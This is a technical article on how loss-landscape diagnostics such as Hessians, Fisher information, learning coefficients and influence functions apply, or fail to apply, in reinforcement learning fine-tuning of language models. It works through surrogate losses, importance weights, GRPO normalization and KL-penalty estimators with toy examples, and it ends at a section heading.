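# Loss-landscape diagnostics in reinforcement learning fine-tuning

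## What the diagnostics need and what reinforcement learning takes away

The loss landscape of a neural network is its training loss viewed as a function of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Loss-landscape diagnostics measure properties of that function, such as how sharply it curves, which directions are flat, and how its lowest point would move if the training data changed slightly. Researchers use them to track training and compare the solutions it reaches. Most of these tools come from supervised learning, where the data exist before training begins. Large language models now also go through reinforcement learning fine-tuning, in which the model generates its own training data and a reward scores the results. Some of the assumptions behind the diagnostics no longer hold in this setting.

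Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text. Let w stand for all the weights, q for the distribution that the text comes from, and p_w(x) for the probability that the model gives to a text x. The pretraining loss is

L(w) = E[−log p_w(x)], with x drawn from q.

The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the text that occurs. We can't average over every possible text, so we average −log p_w(x) over a sample of n texts and call the result Lₙ(w). The weights appear only inside the logarithm, so we can use the same n texts to estimate the loss at w, at a slightly different w, or at the weights of another model with the same architecture.

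### What the diagnostics report

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues measure curvature along different directions, and "sharpness" usually means the largest of them. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable once the learning rate exceeds roughly 2 divided by the sharpness. Calculating sharpness for a large model takes a lot of compute. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, instead search along the direction of the next training update for the smallest step that increases the loss, and divide 2 by that step. The search takes five or six evaluations of the loss. This let them follow curvature in models of up to 7 billion parameters, while most earlier studies used models with about 10 million.

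Fisher information is the average of ∇log p_w(x) ∇log p_w(x)ᵀ over outputs x that the model itself generates. It is large in directions where a small change in the weights w greatly changes the output distribution. As Kunstner, Balles and Hennig explain in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019), it equals the Hessian of the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the model and a slightly shifted copy. For the usual supervised losses, it also approximates the Hessian of the loss, and the approximation improves as the model fits its data better. Much published work uses training labels instead of the model's own outputs, which gives a different matrix, the "empirical Fisher", that in general has no such link to curvature.

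The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how much room the weights have to move around a solution without raising the loss much. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) consider the volume of weights near a local minimum whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the minimum's. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly like ε to the power λ, where λ is the LLC. For the bowl w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, so halving the tolerance halves the volume. For the much flatter w₁²w₂⁴, λ is 1/4, so halving the tolerance removes only about 16% of the volume. A solution with a lower LLC is simpler in the sense that it takes fewer bits to specify. To estimate the LLC, Lau and colleagues move the weights randomly near the minimum, with a pull back towards low loss, and record how far Lₙ rises on average, using the same dataset at every step.

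An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. Let φ(w) be the behaviour of interest, such as the loss on a test sentence, let ℓᵢ be the loss on training example i, and let H be the Hessian of the training loss at its minimum w*. The classical formula is

influence of example i on φ = −∇φ(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(w*).

The last factor is the push that example i exerts on the weights, the inverse Hessian turns that push into a shift in the minimum, and the first factor converts the shift into a change in behaviour. For a strictly convex loss at its minimum, the result approximates the effect of leaving the example out and retraining. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses the method to study how language models learn grammar, notes that the formula then roughly approximates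 the response of a model held close to its present weights and outputs. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse by sampling many nearby weights and taking the negative covariance between ℓᵢ and φ across the sample.

Loss plots show the loss along one or two chosen directions through weight space. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found basins this way. Along random directions, performance stays almost constant up to some distance and then collapses. That distance grows with model size, but the landscape is sharp along worst-case directions.

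Checkpoint interpolation measures the loss along the straight line between two saved sets of weights. The result is usually summarized by the loss barrier. *BUMP* (2026), following Frankle and colleagues, defines the barrier as the highest loss on the line minus the average of the losses at its two ends. A barrier near zero suggests that both models are in the same basin. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports the barrier between independently trained language models, along with perplexity, a rescaled form of the prediction loss.

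### Four requirements

These tools draw, in varying degrees, on four things that pretraining supplies or nearly supplies:

- (a) a scalar function of the weights that one can evaluate at any weights, including perturbed ones that training never visited;
- (b) one sample of data that remains usable when the weights change;
- (c) a point near a local minimum of the function;
- (d) a loss that is a negative log-likelihood, so that exp(−nLₙ(w)) is the probability of the data under the model.

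| Diagnostic | (a) Value at any weights | (b) Reusable sample | (c) Nearby minimum | (d) Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian and sharpness | Yes, close to w | Yes | Only to describe a basin | No |
| Fisher information | No | Inputs only; the model supplies the outputs | Only to stand in for the Hessian | Only to stand in for the Hessian |
| LLC | Yes, close to w | Yes | Yes | In the original theory |
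| Influence functions | Yes, close to w | Yes | Yes | In the Bayesian version |
| Loss plots | Yes | To keep noise down | No | No |
| Checkpoint interpolation | Yes, along the line | To keep noise down | No | No |

The diagnostics in the last two rows work with almost any score. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) interpolates between a language model trained by reinforcement learning and one trained by evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and favours those that raise the reward. It measures task accuracy instead of loss at five points on the line and finds no significant dip between the ends.

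The assumption of a nearby minimum holds only loosely in pretraining too, so reinforcement learning takes away less than it appears to. Kalra and colleagues measured curvature while the loss was still falling. Kreer and colleagues point out that deep networks also have so many flat directions that the Hessian has no inverse. The classical influence formula is then undefined, and the common remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to the Hessian, which amounts to penalizing movement away from the current weights.

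### One step of reinforcement learning fine-tuning

In reinforcement learning the model acts as a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. For a language model, an action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a textbook account of the training loop. Given a prompt, such as an arithmetic problem, the policy generates several responses, called trajectories or rollouts, and a reward function scores each one. The training code compares the scores with a baseline to get advantages, then changes the weights so that tokens in responses that scored above the baseline become more probable and tokens in those that scored below it become less probable. The updated policy then responds to the next prompts.

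Two families of reinforcement learning fine-tuning differ in where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a separate network trained on people's preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic checker that, for instance, compares the final number with the known solution or runs a program's tests.

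The algorithms differ mainly in how they compute the advantage and limit the size of the update. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional network to predict the reward still to come at each token, and uses the prediction as the baseline. It usually takes between one and four gradient steps on each batch of responses. To correct for the drift between steps, it multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the new weights to its probability under the weights that produced it. Once the ratio has moved far enough from 1 in the favoured direction, clipping removes any further incentive. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) describes as a standard choice for that kind of training, keeps the clipped ratio and drops the additional network. Its advantage is

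Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where the group consists of all responses to one prompt. With four responses, one right (reward 1) and three wrong (reward 0), the right one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the prompt gives no signal.

Many set-ups add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting from a frozen reference policy, normally the model before reinforcement learning. PPO implementations traditionally subtract the penalty from the reward, while GRPO puts it in the loss. According to Lambert, many adaptations for reasoning tasks switch it off. These implementations all differentiate a surrogate loss, whose value and curvature need not match those of the expected reward. Methods such as *Flat-RLVR* (2026) still apply sharpness tools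 directly to the surrogate.

In an agentic task, the policy acts over many turns instead of giving one response to one prompt. It issues a search, a click or a command, receives the result, and acts again. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, model a single response as a decision problem that ends after one step. They model an agentic task as a problem with many steps, in which the policy observes only part of the state of the world and the same action can lead to different states. Rewards may arrive at each step, but *SAPO* (2026) notes that feedback is often sparse and delayed, with a single outcome reward at the end. The transcript also mixes the policy's tokens with text from tools and web pages. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-R1*, a software framework for agentic training, mask that outside text from the loss because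 the policy did not generate it.

### A fixed objective without a fixed sample

It is tempting to conclude that reinforcement learning has no loss landscape, because the data change whenever the weights do. That goes too far. Write q_w for the distribution of trajectories that the policy with weights w produces, and r(τ) for the total reward, or return, of a trajectory τ. The expected return is

J(w) = E[r(τ)], with τ drawn from q_w.

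If the experimenter holds the prompts, the environment, the reward function and any reference policy constant, each w has one value of J. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, writes the objective this way, including the KL penalty, and then applies an analysis first developed for supervised fine-tuning. In a small enough environment, one can compute J without sampling. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, train an agent to reach a piece of cheese in a grid with 14,520 possible states. For any weights, they calculate the exact expected return and the regret G(w), which is the best achievable return minus the current one. If rewards or prompts change during training, J itself changes, which is a separate difficulty.

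Reinforcement learning takes away the reusable sample. In L(w), the weights appear inside the average and the distribution q is fixed, whereas in J(w) the weights determine the distribution and the return of a given trajectory does not depend on them. For example, a policy with a single weight w might answer A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ) and B otherwise, where A earns 1 and B earns 0. At w = 0 the policy answers A half the time, so ten responses might include five As, for an average reward of 0.5. At w = 2 the true expected return is 0.88, but re-averaging the ten old rewards still gives 0.5. It would give 0.5 at every other w too, so a plot of that average would be flat.

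There are two ways round this, and both have drawbacks. One is to reweight the old trajectories. Elliott and colleagues multiply each trajectory's regret by an importance weight, its probability under the new model weights divided by its probability under the model weights that generated it. In the toy case each A counts 0.88/0.5 = 1.76 times, and the average is the correct 0.88. The environment's own probabilities cancel from the ratio, so we don't need to know them. But the importance weight is a product over all the actions in the trajectory. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes just 1% more probable, the product is about 21,000, and a few trajectories can dominate the average.

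The other way is to generate fresh rollouts at every new setting of the weights. This is always valid, but the noise no longer cancels. With 100 rollouts and a success rate near one half, each estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of about 7. Small perturbations of the weights will often change the success rate by less than that. In pretraining, both evaluations use the same texts, so much of the sampling error cancels.

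The old sample can become nearly useless over a whole training run. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a model with 4 billion parameters completed 7% of simulated household tasks with only a prompt to reason and act, and 81% after GRPO training. The original model seldom got far enough to show most of what the trained policy does near the end of a successful task.

Reinforcement learning often removes the nearby minimum too. Suppose that people answer A to the toy question nine times in ten. The pretraining loss on their answers is lowest where the model also gives A a probability of 0.9, at w ≈ 2.2, which is an ordinary minimum with curvature on both sides. Now suppose that a reward function assigns a reward of 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B. The expected return keeps rising as w grows, so it has no maximum at any finite w. Without a KL penalty, a finite optimum is not guaranteed. In this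 example, a penalty with a coefficient of 0.4 and a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability restores a finite optimum at w = 2.

The expected return is also not a log-likelihood. It averages rewards, and exp(−n × regret) is not in general the probability that a model assigns to a dataset. This does not affect curvature measurements or loss plots, which need only a smooth function. But the theorems that justify the LLC as a measure of complexity are about likelihoods, so Elliott and colleagues had to prove a counterpart for regret, under conditions on the environment that the supervised version does not need.

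## The training loss and the expected return are different functions

The loss variable in reinforcement learning code holds a surrogate for the expected return. The surrogate is built only to have the right gradient at the weights that generated the current batch, so a curvature estimate or landscape plot computed from it can be misleading. The errors in its value and curvature depend on which surrogate is used, and we can calculate them exactly in examples with one or two actions.

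### The gradient and the Hessian of the expected return

The expected return is a sum over all possible trajectories,

J(w) = Σ q_w(τ) r(τ),

and the weights enter only through the probabilities q_w(τ). For any positive function q, ∇q = q ∇log q. Therefore

∇J(w) = Σ r(τ) ∇q_w(τ) = E[r(τ) s(τ)], where s(τ) = ∇ log q_w(τ).

This is the policy gradient. The vector s(τ), called the score, is the direction in weight space that raises the log-probability of τ fastest. The logarithm turns the probability of a trajectory from a product into a sum. As Lambert shows, the environment's terms vanish when we differentiate this sum, just as they cancel from importance weights. This leaves s = s₁ + s₂ + …, with one term s_t for each action, or for each token in a language model.

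Probabilities add up to 1 at every w, so the average score is zero. Subtracting a constant baseline from r(τ) therefore does not change the expected gradient, and it usually makes the estimate less noisy.

A second differentiation, which *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) carries out in an appendix, gives the true Hessian:

∇²J(w) = E[r(τ) (s sᵀ + ∇² log q_w(τ))].

The first term, the outer product of the score with itself, arises because changing the weights changes which trajectories the policy generates. The second is the curvature of the log-probability of a fixed trajectory. Pretraining has no equivalent of the first term because its data distribution is fixed. *Unifying Gradient Estimators for Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Off-Policy Evaluation* (Tang, Kozuno and colleagues, 2021) points out that, as a result, differentiating a gradient estimate again gives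 a valid Hessian estimate for a supervised loss but can lose terms for an expected return.

Long responses cause trouble in the outer product. Since s is a sum over tokens, s sᵀ contains a term s_t s_tᵀ for each token and a cross term s_t s_uᵀ for each ordered pair of different tokens. A response of 2,000 tokens has 2,000 single-token terms and almost 4 million cross terms.

### Three surrogates with the same gradient

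Suppose we sample a batch of trajectories using weights w₀ and assign each trajectory τ a fixed advantage A(τ). Let ρ_t(w) be the probability of token t under weights w divided by its probability under w₀. Three surrogates are common. Training code minimizes their negatives, but we write them so that higher is better.

1. **Advantage times log-probability:** the average of A(τ) log q_w(τ). This is the simple policy-gradient loss that Lambert gives as a three-line code snippet.
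2. **Per-token ratio:** the average of A(τ) Σ ρ_t(w). PPO and GRPO use this before clipping.
3. **Whole-sequence ratio:** the average of A(τ) Π ρ_t(w), where the product of the token ratios is the importance weight of the trajectory.

At w₀ every ratio equals 1, and all three have the gradient E[A(τ) s(τ)]. Their second derivatives at w₀ are

- log-probability: E[A ∇² log q_w];
- per-token ratio: E[A Σ (s_t s_tᵀ + ∇² log π_t)], where π_t is the probability of token t;
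- whole-sequence ratio: E[A (s sᵀ + ∇² log q_w)].

The Hessian of the log-probability surrogate omits the outer product of the log-probability gradient with itself. The per-token ratio surrogate includes this product for each token but omits the cross terms between different tokens. In general, only the whole-sequence ratio surrogate has the same Hessian as the expected return, and only if the reward does not depend on the weights and the baseline does not depend on the response.

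### One action, then two

The policy from the previous section answers A with probability π = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ) and B otherwise. A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0, so the expected return is J = π. At π = 0.8, the gradient of J with respect to w is π(1 − π) = 0.16, and the second derivative is π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) = −0.096.

Without a baseline, the log-probability surrogate is 0.8 log π(w), because 80% of the samples are As and only As are rewarded. Its gradient is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which matches the gradient of the expected return. Its second derivative is 0.8 × (−0.16) = −0.128, which is a third larger in magnitude than that of the expected return.

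With a baseline of 0.8, A has an advantage of 0.2 and B of −0.8. The surrogate becomes

0.8 × 0.2 × log π − 0.2 × 0.8 × log(1 − π) = 0.16 log(π/(1 − π)) = 0.16w.

This is a straight line, so its curvature is zero at every w, though its gradient is still right. The baseline leaves both derivatives of the true objective unchanged but removes all the surrogate's curvature, because ∇² log π is −0.16 for both answers and the advantages average to zero. *Flat-RLVR* uses the same cancellation in its analysis of language models. Under an approximation that treats the network as nearly linear in its weights, the ∇² log q term drops out because the advantages in a group sum to zero, leaving only outer products. In a real network the cancellation is incomplete, but a Hessian routine applied to this loss would still miss the outer products.

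The ratio surrogate with the same baseline is

0.8 × 0.2 × π/0.8 − 0.2 × 0.8 × (1 − π)/0.2 = π − 0.8.

This is J(w) − J(w₀), so it has the same slope and curvature as J(w). Its value at the sampling weights w₀ is 0 whether the policy is right 1% or 99% of the time.

Suppose the policy now answers two questions in a row with the same weight w and earns 1 only if both answers are A. The expected return is J = π² = 0.64, with a gradient of 0.256 and a second derivative of −0.1024. Only the sequence AA earns anything, and it makes up 64% of the samples, so without a baseline the per-token surrogate is 0.64 × (π/0.8 + π/0.8) = 1.6π. Its gradient matches that of J, at 1.6 × 0.16 = 0.256, but its second derivative is 1.6 × (−0.096) = −0.1536. The difference of 0.0512 is the cross term, 0.64 × 2 × 0.2 × 0.2, which the surrogate omits. This term is positive because raising w makes A more likely on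 both questions, and a higher chance of A on one question makes answering A on the other worth more.

| Function, at π = 0.8 | Value, one action | Second derivative, one action | Value, two actions | Second derivative, two actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return J | 0.8 | −0.096 | 0.64 | −0.1024 |
| Log-probability, no baseline | −0.179 | −0.128 | −0.286 | −0.2048 |
| Log-probability, baseline J(w₀) | 0.222 | 0 | 0.355 | 0 |
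| Per-token ratio, baseline J(w₀) | 0 | −0.096 | 0 | −0.1536 |
| Whole-sequence ratio, baseline J(w₀) | 0 | −0.096 | 0 | −0.1024 |

All five rows have the same gradient, 0.16 with one action and 0.256 with two.

*Taylor Expansion Policy Optimization* (2020) gives a general account of what the per-token ratio leaves out. It writes the expected return of a new policy as the return of the sampling policy plus a series of corrections, in which the k-th correction involves products of k ratios. With ρ = π/0.8, the two-action example becomes

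π² = 0.64 + 1.28(ρ − 1) + 0.64(ρ − 1)².

The per-token surrogate stops after the linear term. The last term and its slope are both zero at the sampling weights, but its second derivative there is the missing 0.0512. The error grows as the new policy moves away from the sampling policy. If the new policy answers A only 20% of the time, the true success rate is 0.04, while the first two terms give −0.32.

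*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) describes the same error in terms of histories. Per-token ratios correct the probability of each action, but the text before that action and the estimate of what follows still come from the old policy. In the example, the surrogate evaluates the new first answer with the old second answer, and the new second answer with the old first answer, but never both new answers together. The paper's bound on the error grows with the drift summed over the trajectory, so an approximation that is close for a short answer can be poor for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

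Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, derive what they call the Hessian of the objective and use it to screen out tokens that would destabilize training. Their proof differentiates the action probabilities but holds the distribution of states and the advantages fixed, so the result is not the curvature of the expected return. It has the per-token form, without cross terms, and would give −0.1536 in the two-action example. It may well be good enough for spotting a dangerous update.

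### Estimators that survive a second differentiation

One repair is to write an objective that automatic differentiation can handle correctly any number of times. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *DiCE*, multiply each reward by a factor

□ = exp(ℓ − ⊥ℓ),

where ℓ is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the actions that could have influenced that reward, and ⊥ tells the software to treat what follows it as a constant. The exponent is zero, so □ always evaluates to 1. Its gradient is □ ∇ℓ. Because □ is still there after the first differentiation, the second one produces both terms of the true Hessian. The same factor can be written as a trajectory's probability divided by a frozen copy of that probability, which makes it the whole-sequence ratio at the sampling weights. Without a baseline, the DiCE objective also evaluates to the average reward of the batch, so its printed value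 means something.

DiCE also handles rewards that depend directly on the weights, where simpler methods fail. In one of Foerster and colleagues' examples, x is 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise, and the payoff is 1 − θ when x is 1 and 1 + θ when x is 0. The expected payoff is 1 + θ − 2θ², whose second derivative is −4. Building a surrogate, differentiating it, and then building a second surrogate from the result gives −2 instead, because the first surrogate treated the payoff as a fixed number, which removed its dependence on θ. Foerster and colleagues point out that any penalty that depends on the policy, such as one on low entropy, creates the same problem, so a KL penalty does too.

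The estimator was tested on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which two players choose to cooperate or defect, and whose exact derivatives could be calculated. With 100,000 samples, the estimated gradient had a correlation of 0.999 with the true one, and the estimated Hessian a correlation of 0.97. Both policies were tiny. The size of a language model is not in itself an obstacle, because software can multiply the Hessian by a chosen vector without storing the matrix, but noise is a more serious problem.

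If the scores of different tokens are roughly independent, fluctuations in the component of s along a given direction grow in proportion to the square root of the response length. The Hessian uses the square of this component, whose fluctuations grow in proportion to the length. Going from 20 tokens to 2,000 then multiplies the noise in the gradient estimate by 10 and the noise in the Hessian estimate by 100. Keeping the same absolute error would take 100 times as many rollouts for the gradient and 10,000 times as many for the Hessian.

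Tang and colleagues measured the resulting trade-off. They showed that DiCE is equivalent to differentiating an importance-sampling estimate of the return. A popular low-variance alternative is equivalent to using the per-token ratio, and its Hessian is biased even when the data come from the current policy. They compared each estimate with the exact Hessian in random environments with 10 states and 5 actions. When the data came from a different policy, the per-token version was the most accurate at small sample sizes, but a version that also keeps products of two ratios overtook it with more samples. They then trained simulated robots to adapt quickly to new goals, using 20 trajectories of 100 steps for each goal. The method based on unbiased DiCE-style Hessians generally did worst, probably because of its variance, and the two-ratio version did only marginally better than the per-token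 one.

The noise problem persists in newer work. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) finds that reliable training with exact second derivatives needs a Hessian batch orders of magnitude larger than the gradient batches, and proposes a variant that drops the Hessian. *Loaded DiCE* (2019) reduces the variance by letting the estimator use a learned prediction of future reward instead of the sampled rewards the original needed. However, GRPO-style training has no such predictor.

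Which Hessian to use depends on the question. A meta-gradient measures how performance after an update depends on the weights before it. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (2022) shows that using the Hessian of the expected return to compute a meta-gradient adds bias, because the update followed a gradient computed from a finite batch. We need the surrogate's curvature to predict what the optimizer will do with a particular batch, such as whether the next step will overshoot on it. Questions about the policy, such as whether it sits on a broad plateau of good behaviour, require the expected return J.

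### Measuring the return at other weights

Landscape plots, interpolation and worst-case sharpness need the value of J at weights some distance from w₀. We can get it from fresh rollouts or by reweighting old ones.

Estimating curvature from fresh rollouts takes many more samples than estimating slope. In the one-action example, suppose we measure the success rate at w₀ and at w₀ ± 0.5. The slope estimate uses the difference between the two outer points, which is 0.16. About 300 rollouts at each outer point are enough to measure it with a standard error of one fifth of its size. The curvature estimate uses the sum of the outer values minus twice the middle one, which is only −0.024. Measuring that to the same relative precision takes about 43,000 rollouts at each of the three points.

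Importance weights avoid the new rollouts, but on long responses they use up the old ones. A standard measure of what remains is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If the weights are all equal, it is the number of rollouts. If one weight dwarfs the rest, it is about 1. Suppose the log-ratios of the tokens are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05, meaning that a typical token's probability changes by about 5%. Over T tokens the log of the importance weight has variance V = 0.0025T, and the effective fraction of the sample is about exp(−V):

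| Tokens in the response | Variance V | Effective fraction of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 20,000 | 50 | practically nothing |

At 2,000 tokens, a batch of 1,000 rollouts has an effective sample size of about 7. In this model, V is also twice the KL divergence between the two policies over a whole response, so the effective sample size depends on the total drift, however it is spread over the tokens. Real log-ratios are neither independent nor Gaussian, so the exact percentages will differ, but a perturbation that is small at each token can still make the old sample useless.

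Designers of training algorithms face the same problem. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains that the gradient of the true whole-response objective is usually unusable, because response probabilities span a huge range and have high variance. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) presents the per-token ratios of PPO and GRPO as an approximation to their product, which is unstable. In this account, clipping or a KL penalty keeps the policy close enough for the approximation to hold.

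Some methods compromise between the two. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) weights token t by the product of the ratios up to and including t. This corrects for the text before the token but omits the ratios of later tokens, whose contribution to the variance grows exponentially with the remaining length. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a variant of GRPO, uses one ratio for the whole response but takes its T-th root, where T is the number of tokens. The root keeps the ratio in a manageable range, but the same paper notes that the result is biased as an importance weight. The root also distorts the curvature. Apart from an overall factor of 1/T, it gives the s sᵀ term only 1/T of its proper weight relative to ∇² log q.

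*Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) argues that a whole-response ratio is the right match for a reward given to the whole response. Two responses that begin with the same words get identical token ratios on those words, even if one full response has become much more probable under the new policy and the other much less. The paper still uses clipping to control the variance.

### What clipping and group normalization add

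Clipping has no effect at the sampling weights, where every ratio is 1, but it changes the surrogate a short distance away. PPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio, and separately by the ratio clipped to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, then uses the smaller result. In the one-action example, B has a negative advantage, and its ratio falls to 0.8 when π reaches 0.84. Beyond that point the B samples contribute a constant, and the surrogate's slope with respect to π drops from 1 to 0.2. At π = 0.96 the ratio for A reaches 1.2, the contribution of the A samples also becomes constant, and the surrogate levels off at 0.064, whereas a perfect policy would improve the expected return by 0.2.

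If π falls instead, the unclipped result is always the smaller one, so the surrogate follows the true decline exactly. A plot of the surrogate would show a slope on one side of the current policy and a plateau on the other, with kinks at 0.84 and 0.96 where the second derivative does not exist. The plateau comes from the training algorithm and is not a feature of the expected return.

Group normalization changes the objective itself. For a right-or-wrong reward and a large group, the standard deviation that GRPO divides by is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate on the prompt. Each prompt then contributes ∇p/√(p(1 − p)) to the gradient, so a prompt with p = 0.99 counts five times as much, per unit of ∇p, as one with p = 0.5. This contribution is the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p), so GRPO in effect maximizes the average of that function over prompts, and raises the average success rate only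 indirectly. The ratio surrogate's curvature does not match the new objective either, because the code treats the standard deviation as a constant although it depends on the weights. At π = 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.4, and the surrogate has a slope of 0.16/0.4 = 0.4, which is correct for 2 arcsin(√π). Its second derivative is −0.096/0.4 = −0.24, but the correct value is −0.12.

Small groups also distort the surrogate. With four responses and a success rate of 0.8, all four rewards are equal 41% of the time, which makes the prompt's surrogate flat at all weights even though its expected return still slopes. GRPO's baseline includes the reward of the response being scored, which shrinks the gradient slightly. Lambert describes averaging only the other responses' rewards instead, which keeps the estimate unbiased. The original GRPO objective also averages over the tokens within each response,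 so a token in a long response gets less weight than one in a short response. With all these changes, even the gradient no longer exactly matches that of the expected return.

### KL penalties in the loss

A KL penalty adds a term whose gradient is easy to get wrong. The divergence of the policy from its reference is

KL = E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))], with y drawn from π.

The weights appear in the logarithm and also in the distribution that y comes from. If the code estimates the KL from samples and differentiates the estimate, it catches only the first dependence. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this mistake in several open-source projects and in the published pseudocode for GRPO. They work out what three common estimates do when they sit in the loss:

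- **The log-ratio itself, log(π/π_ref), known as K1.** Its gradient is ∇log π, which averages to zero. The penalty adds noise and no restraint.
- **A lower-variance version, log(π/π_ref) + π_ref/π − 1, known as K3, which GRPO uses.** Its gradient is that of the KL in the opposite direction, from the reference to the policy. All of the restraint comes from the added terms, whose purpose was only to reduce variance.
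- **Half the squared log-ratio.** This is a biased estimate of the KL, yet its gradient is correct.

In the one-action example, if the reference policy answers A half the time, the true KL is 0.193. The next table compares its derivatives with those of the three estimates. The last row covers the traditional arrangement, used here with the ratio surrogate, in which the code subtracts the log-ratio from the reward as a fixed number.

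| How the code handles the penalty | First derivative | Second derivative |
|---|---|---|
| True KL | 0.222 | 0.027 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | −0.160 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.300 | 0.340 |
| Half the squared log-ratio in the loss | 0.222 | 0.129 |
| K1 in the reward, as a fixed number | 0.222 | −0.133 |

Two of the four implementations have the right slope, but none has the right curvature. The one GRPO uses overstates the curvature more than twelvefold. The implementation in the last row gets the curvature wrong because the penalty depends on the weights but the code treats it as a constant, which is the reason Foerster and colleagues gave. DiCE would recover the correct curvature, 0.027, if the log-ratio stays differentiable.

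The wrong gradient can also change where training settles. In the previous section's KL penalty example, the optimum was at w = 2, where the policy answers A 88% of the time. With K3 in the loss, training would instead settle at 81%. Tang and Munos observed a similar shift in a problem with 100 possible actions, where the policy converged to the optimum for the reversed KL.

In language models, the effect depends on how far the policy moves. When Tang and Munos trained an 8B-parameter model on mathematics problems with a small penalty, K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar trade-offs between reward and KL. They suggest that the two directions of the KL nearly agree when the policies are close. They also trained an 8B model to imitate a 70B model by minimizing the KL alone, with the two policies far apart at the start. The correct token-level gradient reduced the KL steadily,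 while the K3 version made little progress. Gradients that also accounted for each token's effect on later tokens reduced the KL faster. A token-by-token penalty ignores that effect, which is the same omission as the missing cross terms above.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared both estimates in both positions, training two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems:

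| Estimate and position | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Biased | Unstable at some coefficients |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss (GRPO) | Biased | Stable |

The unbiased arrangement gave the best results on mathematics and on out-of-domain questions in physics, chemistry and biology. GRPO's version still trained stably, so a smooth run is not evidence that the penalty has the intended gradient. Shah and colleagues add that none of the four arrangements is unbiased once the rollouts come from an older policy.

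### A GRPO loss near zero

GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group. On the first gradient step after sampling, every ratio is 1, so if the code averages over tokens within each response and then over responses, the surrogate is exactly zero, whether the policy solves 5% of the problems or 95%. A logged loss near zero therefore does not mean that the policy is good or that training has converged. In the one-action example, the surrogate is zero but its slope is 0.16. The average reward of the batch, which training code can also log, is an estimate of J.

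A few things can move the loss away from zero. If the code takes several steps on one batch, the surrogate estimates the improvement over the policy that generated the batch, in units of the group's standard deviation. Moving from π = 0.8 to 0.83 gives a gain of 0.03/0.4 = 0.075, which appears as a loss of −0.075. The next batch of rollouts resets the loss to zero. A KL penalty adds its coefficient times the estimated KL to the loss, so the loss tends to start at zero and rise as the policy moves away from the reference policy, often while the reward is also rising. With a coefficient of 0.04, the KL of 0.193 in the example would add about 0.008 to the loss.

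The logged loss also depends on how the code averages over tokens. Suppose a group has one right answer of 100 tokens with an advantage of +1, and one wrong answer of 300 tokens with an advantage of −1. Averaging over all 400 tokens gives a surrogate of −0.5 and a logged loss of 0.5, which is nonzero only because the answers differ in length.

If none of this explains the first-step value, it is worth investigating. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* notes that one piece of software typically generates the responses and another computes the gradients. If the two assign different probabilities to the same tokens, and the code divides one probability by the other, the ratios will differ from 1 before the first weight update.

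## When the objective moves or does not exist

The expected return J(w) is a fixed function of the weights only while the prompts, environment, reward function and reference policy stay the same. Many training runs change at least one of these. Even when these all stay fixed, some updates do not follow the gradient of any function. If the software that generates responses assigns slightly different probabilities from the software that computes gradients, the data come from a different policy than the one being differentiated.

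### A surface that moves during training

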